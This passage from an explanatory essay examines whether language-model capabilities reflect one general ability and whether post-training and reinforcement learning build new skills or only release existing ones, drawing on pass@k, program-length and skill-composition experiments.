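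That does not prove that the models' skills are separate, because a single graded ability could produce nearly the same pattern. Two tasks that both take a person two hours can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so the same level of ability would be enough for some two-hour tasks and not for others. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to compare which tasks different models succeed at.

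### Whether there is one general ability

Nguyen and Fithian assume that one number per model is enough, but they note that anyone using such a scale has to check whether more numbers would fit better. Other researchers have examined this directly. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and three dimensions for about 97%. They also used a smooth S-shaped curve to predict several supposedly emergent abilities from the performance of weaker models.

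Separate stores of facts would produce a correlation between models' scores in different subjects, even if the models had no general competence that they applied to everything. Suppose three models of increasing size know 200, 400 and 800 facts about history, and the same numbers about chemistry. Their history scores would predict their chemistry scores perfectly, even though no fact about one subject helps with the other. Both scores would rise because larger models, trained on more text, store more facts about every subject.

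The quantisation model gives a similar result for skills. If every model learns the same all-or-nothing skills, or quanta, in the same order, we can work out which ones a model has from how many it has learned. One number would then describe each model completely, even though no skill was learned by degrees. Finding that a few dimensions describe the differences between models is therefore good evidence that they improve in a common order, but it gives little reason to think that one mechanism is responsible.

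Training that concentrates on particular subjects should disturb that order, and some evidence suggests it has. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, subjects that developers have targeted and where software can easily check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models no external tools. If a single ability were behind all these scores, progress should have accelerated on all of them. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a change there.

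## What it takes to bring out a capability

To make a model better at mathematics or programming, developers usually concentrate on those subjects in post-training, which can raise scores by tens of percentage points. But post-training uses far less text than pre-training, so some researchers doubt that it teaches a model much. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

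Zhou and colleagues supported the hypothesis by training a pre-trained model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 examples. Other researchers adapted models by training extra weights amounting to less than 1% of the model's size, or by writing a careful prompt without changing any weights. Critics replied that models keep improving on many tasks with much more post-training. Both observations can be true because the hypothesis did not specify how well a model had to perform or how much training or prompting it could receive.

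### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put numbers on both. They treat a task as a range of questions, the frequency of each question, and a rule for scoring the answers. Then they define three quantities:

complexity of a task at score δ = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

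complexity given a model = length of the shortest such program that may also use the model's weights

information the model has about the task at score δ = the first length − the second

(Kolmogorov complexity, which concerns programs that print one fixed string, makes no allowance for a partly correct result.)

Suppose the task is to reproduce an addition table whose answers were filled in at random. A perfect score takes about 60,600 bits. Getting half the answers right takes at most 30,300, because a program can store only half the rows. If a model has memorised the first half of the table, a program that uses the model can reach 50% with almost no additional bits, but it still has to supply the other 30,300 to reach 100%. The number of bits is defined for a particular score, so this one quantity reflects both information and degree of competence.

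A model can score high on a task without having much information about it. A few hundred bits of Python can add any two-digit numbers, so no model can have more information than that about ordinary addition, even if it never makes a mistake. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many tasks that need a long program without a model need only a short one with a pre-trained model.

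### What 4,358 bits can do

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones in three ways. A program could give the model a prompt containing examples, store training examples and train the model on them, or store an adapter's weights. Prompts usually made the best short programs, training examples the best medium-length ones, and adapters the best long ones.

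Without help, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), about a fourteenth of the length of the random addition table, raised the score of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it only a little further, to 78.4%.

A short program can contain a whole method, as the column program for addition does, so a program's shortness alone doesn't prove that the skill came from the model. A comparison with untrained models is better evidence. With random weights, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 scored at most 1.1% with any of the programs, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained version.

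Reaching a pre-trained model's best score could take a much longer program. The smaller Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes), and SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). The SmolLM3 figure is roughly the size of the whole model and is probably far too high, because a program could store the training examples, which take up only about 30 million bits, and repeat the training.

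For post-trained versions of both models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had made the models' best performance easy to reach, as the hypothesis predicts. But SmolLM3's best score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, so post-training may have added something that none of the programs could bring out of the pre-trained model.

The program lengths are only upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also cannot calculate how much information a model has about the tasks, because the complexity of the tasks without a model is unknown. Both models' post-training data included the GSM8K training questions, which may explain some of the fall in program length.

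The definition also places no limit on how long a program may run. A short program, such as AlphaZero's training program, can build a skill through a great deal of computation. This matters for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and the check on each final answer supplies at most one bit. It is not a serious problem for prompts, which leave the weights unchanged.

### Repeated attempts

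In the usual form of this training, a model makes several attempts at each problem and a program checks the answers. The training method GRPO, which most of the studies below use, then gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward for the problem) / standard deviation of the rewards

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts out of eight are right, each gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the six wrong ones gets −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards about the problems it most needs to learn.

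This suggests that reinforcement learning can only make a model better at what it already does occasionally. Researchers test the idea with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100). Suppose it solves two problems at that rate, and reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, while its average pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%.

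Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one or a few attempts, but the models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

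Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied makes a model find existing solutions more efficiently but gives it no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. On a set of competition problems, the starting model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this test used only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on written solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did better than its starting model at every *k*. Those solutions brought in methods from outside the model, which feedback that only marks answers right or wrong cannot do.

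### Lucky guesses and easy problems

One reply is that pass@*k* may give starting models credit for guesses. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning and reduces the number of right answers reached by bad reasoning. The concern is reasonable because Yue and colleagues used AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

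However, guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that the starting model had answered. For 24 of the 25 problems, the reasoning was correct in at least one solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object to the choice of problems. If a starting model can already solve most of a benchmark within 100 attempts, pass@100 can detect little improvement, and training puts little pressure on the model to learn anything new. Averaging over easy and hard problems could also hide new skills that affect only the hard ones. To avoid this, they built a task that no model could have seen.

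### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by reordering it, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They first taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function did. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in succession, without showing it the definitions again. The test problems used functions that had not appeared during reinforcement learning.

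After reinforcement learning on problems with only two functions, the model's accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on those with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought almost no improvement on these longer problems. Repeatedly training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the two-function problems never raised its accuracy with three functions above 2.6%. The skill that reinforcement learning produced was still far from complete, since a model that gets single functions right 90% of the time and makes no extra mistakes in combining them should solve 73% of the three-function problems, not 30%.

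Learning to combine string functions also helped with Countdown, a game where the player reaches a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown, but had never trained on combining them, scored 35% on harder puzzles after practising combinations of string functions. This is hard to explain as better recall of particular solutions.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown puzzles to test new combinations separately from longer problems. They removed from training every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with its extensions to four numbers. The starting model sometimes wrote expressions of this form, but they very rarely solved the puzzle it was given, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. After reinforcement learning on the other puzzles, the model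 could solve the removed ones. It had apparently learned when to use a form of expression it could already write.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* that this kind of learning depends on having the component skills first. They invented biographies and asked questions such as "What is the job of the business partner of the magazine's new chief editor?" The model had to read the editor's name in the prompt and recall the business partner from its training.

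One version of the model learned the two skills separately, and another trained directly on the combined questions. The second got 90% right when the chain of relations was familiar, but only 18% when it included a relation missing from its training questions. After reinforcement learning, the first version did much better on these unfamiliar questions. It also still outperformed its starting model when both had 512 attempts per question, whereas the second version had lost its advantage over its starting model by 32 attempts. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less.

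However, learning skills separately does not teach a model to combine them if its training never requires it to. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the models mostly failed on problems that required two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for operations on lists and other data structures. Practice on single insertions and deletions hardly helped with sequences of them, but practice on sequences helped with both.

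The task is difficult partly because errors accumulate over a long sequence, but He and colleagues also found that practice at single operations did little to improve a model's ability to switch between insertions and deletions.

Training on combined problems can also help with ordinary mathematics. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) linked existing problems so that a model needed the answer to one to solve the next. A model with 14 billion weights averaged 41.8% across six benchmarks after reinforcement learning on the linked problems, compared with 37.5% after reinforcement learning on the original ones. These scores measure success on a single attempt, so the gain could come from new skills or from more reliable use of old ones.

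### Why the experiments disagree

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that knowing the separate skills was not enough, even when reinforcement learning required combining them. They taught a small Qwen model arithmetic in which numbers wrapped round at 11 and were represented by arbitrary symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model could reason forwards from the beginning or backwards from the end.

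After reinforcement learning, models that had learned only one method of reasoning reached about 50% to 60% on longer problems. A model that had seen both methods reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which to use for each type of problem. Models could also get better at a method they already used. The model that had learned only to reason backwards went from 38.9% to 96.0% on longer problems of the type that suits that method. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw reinforcement learning produce a new method.

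They then linked several problems into a chain. If the model's earlier training had included some chains of two problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved its accuracy on chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning didn't help, even though the model could do the separate parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the results for string functions.

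*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that the result of training depends on whether the model can perform each component skill separately and whether it ever produces a complete solution within the number of attempts that training allows. An investigator can measure both beforehand. If a model has the component skills but never produces a complete solution in those attempts, training has no success to reward.

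To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying them in that order turns 47851 into 78514 and then into 08514. Qu gave three small models different preparation, followed by the same reinforcement learning on sequences of two to four operations. The table gives their accuracy on new sequences before and after reinforcement learning:

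| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation and 300 sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations and 100 sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both operations and 300 sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

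All three models could perform both operations almost perfectly after learning them separately, but only Gemma then learned to combine them. Qu found a likely reason in the training logs. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts per problem. Those few successes seem to have been enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

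The same explanation may reconcile the earlier experiments. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve about 5% of three-function problems, so it probably also solved some two-function problems, which training could then reward. The model that never saw linked problems may have had no successes to reward. The number of attempts also matters, because if a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group of eight in 1,250 will contain a success.

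Qu's second measurement predicts the results better than the first. Models that had learned only the first operation and then seen 300 sequences still failed almost every test of the second operation by itself. Yet they sometimes used it correctly within a sequence, and they improved with reinforcement learning. Testing a skill by itself can evidently miss it if the model has it only in context. Qu accepts that the experiments do not yet show that testing component skills improves the predictions. The experiments also involve only small models and artificial tasks.

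If reinforcement learning stalls because a model rarely succeeds, a few worked solutions should help. Cai and colleagues had a model attempt each problem 256 times to find those it could barely solve or could not solve at all. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then used reinforcement learning on a wider set. Across five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the training included a stronger model's solutions, the gain is better evidence for the combination of methods than for reinforcement learning alone.

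### Releasing a capability or building one

A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time may still be able to solve it reliably if a better prompt would raise that figure to 90%. A fair test for a hidden capability should therefore include a search for the best prompt before any further training. Yue and colleagues gave their starting models no examples in the prompt, to compare them with the trained models on equal terms, so their results may understate what the starting models could do.

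If a short prompt brings a model to the same score as reinforcement learning does, including on new problems, then the training mostly released a capability the model already had, much as thinking before answering can bring out a stored fact. The case that training built the capability is stronger if no prompt or small amount of training comes close to the same score, and if the model goes from no successes in many attempts to regular success. Investigators should compare results problem by problem, because averages can hide both gains and losses.

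Even then, whether a model succeeds at all depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of solving it within 512. The gap Cheng and colleagues found at 512 attempts is good evidence that the solutions were rare before reinforcement learning, but it cannot show that they were absent.

Counting bits does not provide a sharp boundary either, because a solution that takes few bits to specify can still be impractical to find. Telling someone which attempt in a numbered list is a model's first success at a problem takes about 7 bits on average if the model succeeds 2% of the time, and about 21 bits if it succeeds once in a million attempts. The difference is only 14 bits, but finding the rarer success takes 20,000 times as many attempts.

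It also matters where the solutions come from. A model that learns from a stronger model's worked answers gets some of the method from that model, whereas one that has only a check on its final answers has to find the method among its own attempts. Testing the latter on functions or combinations that were absent from reinforcement learning can show whether it has learned something general, as in the tests by Yuan and colleagues and Park and colleagues.

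Behaviour alone may still not show whether the model already had a mechanism for combining its skills. Cheng and colleagues suggest investigating how reinforcement learning recruits the attention heads that retrieve facts from the weights and from the prompt. If those heads worked together before this training, but too weakly to determine the answer, then the training strengthened an existing procedure. If they became connected only during the training, then it built the procedure from parts the model already had.
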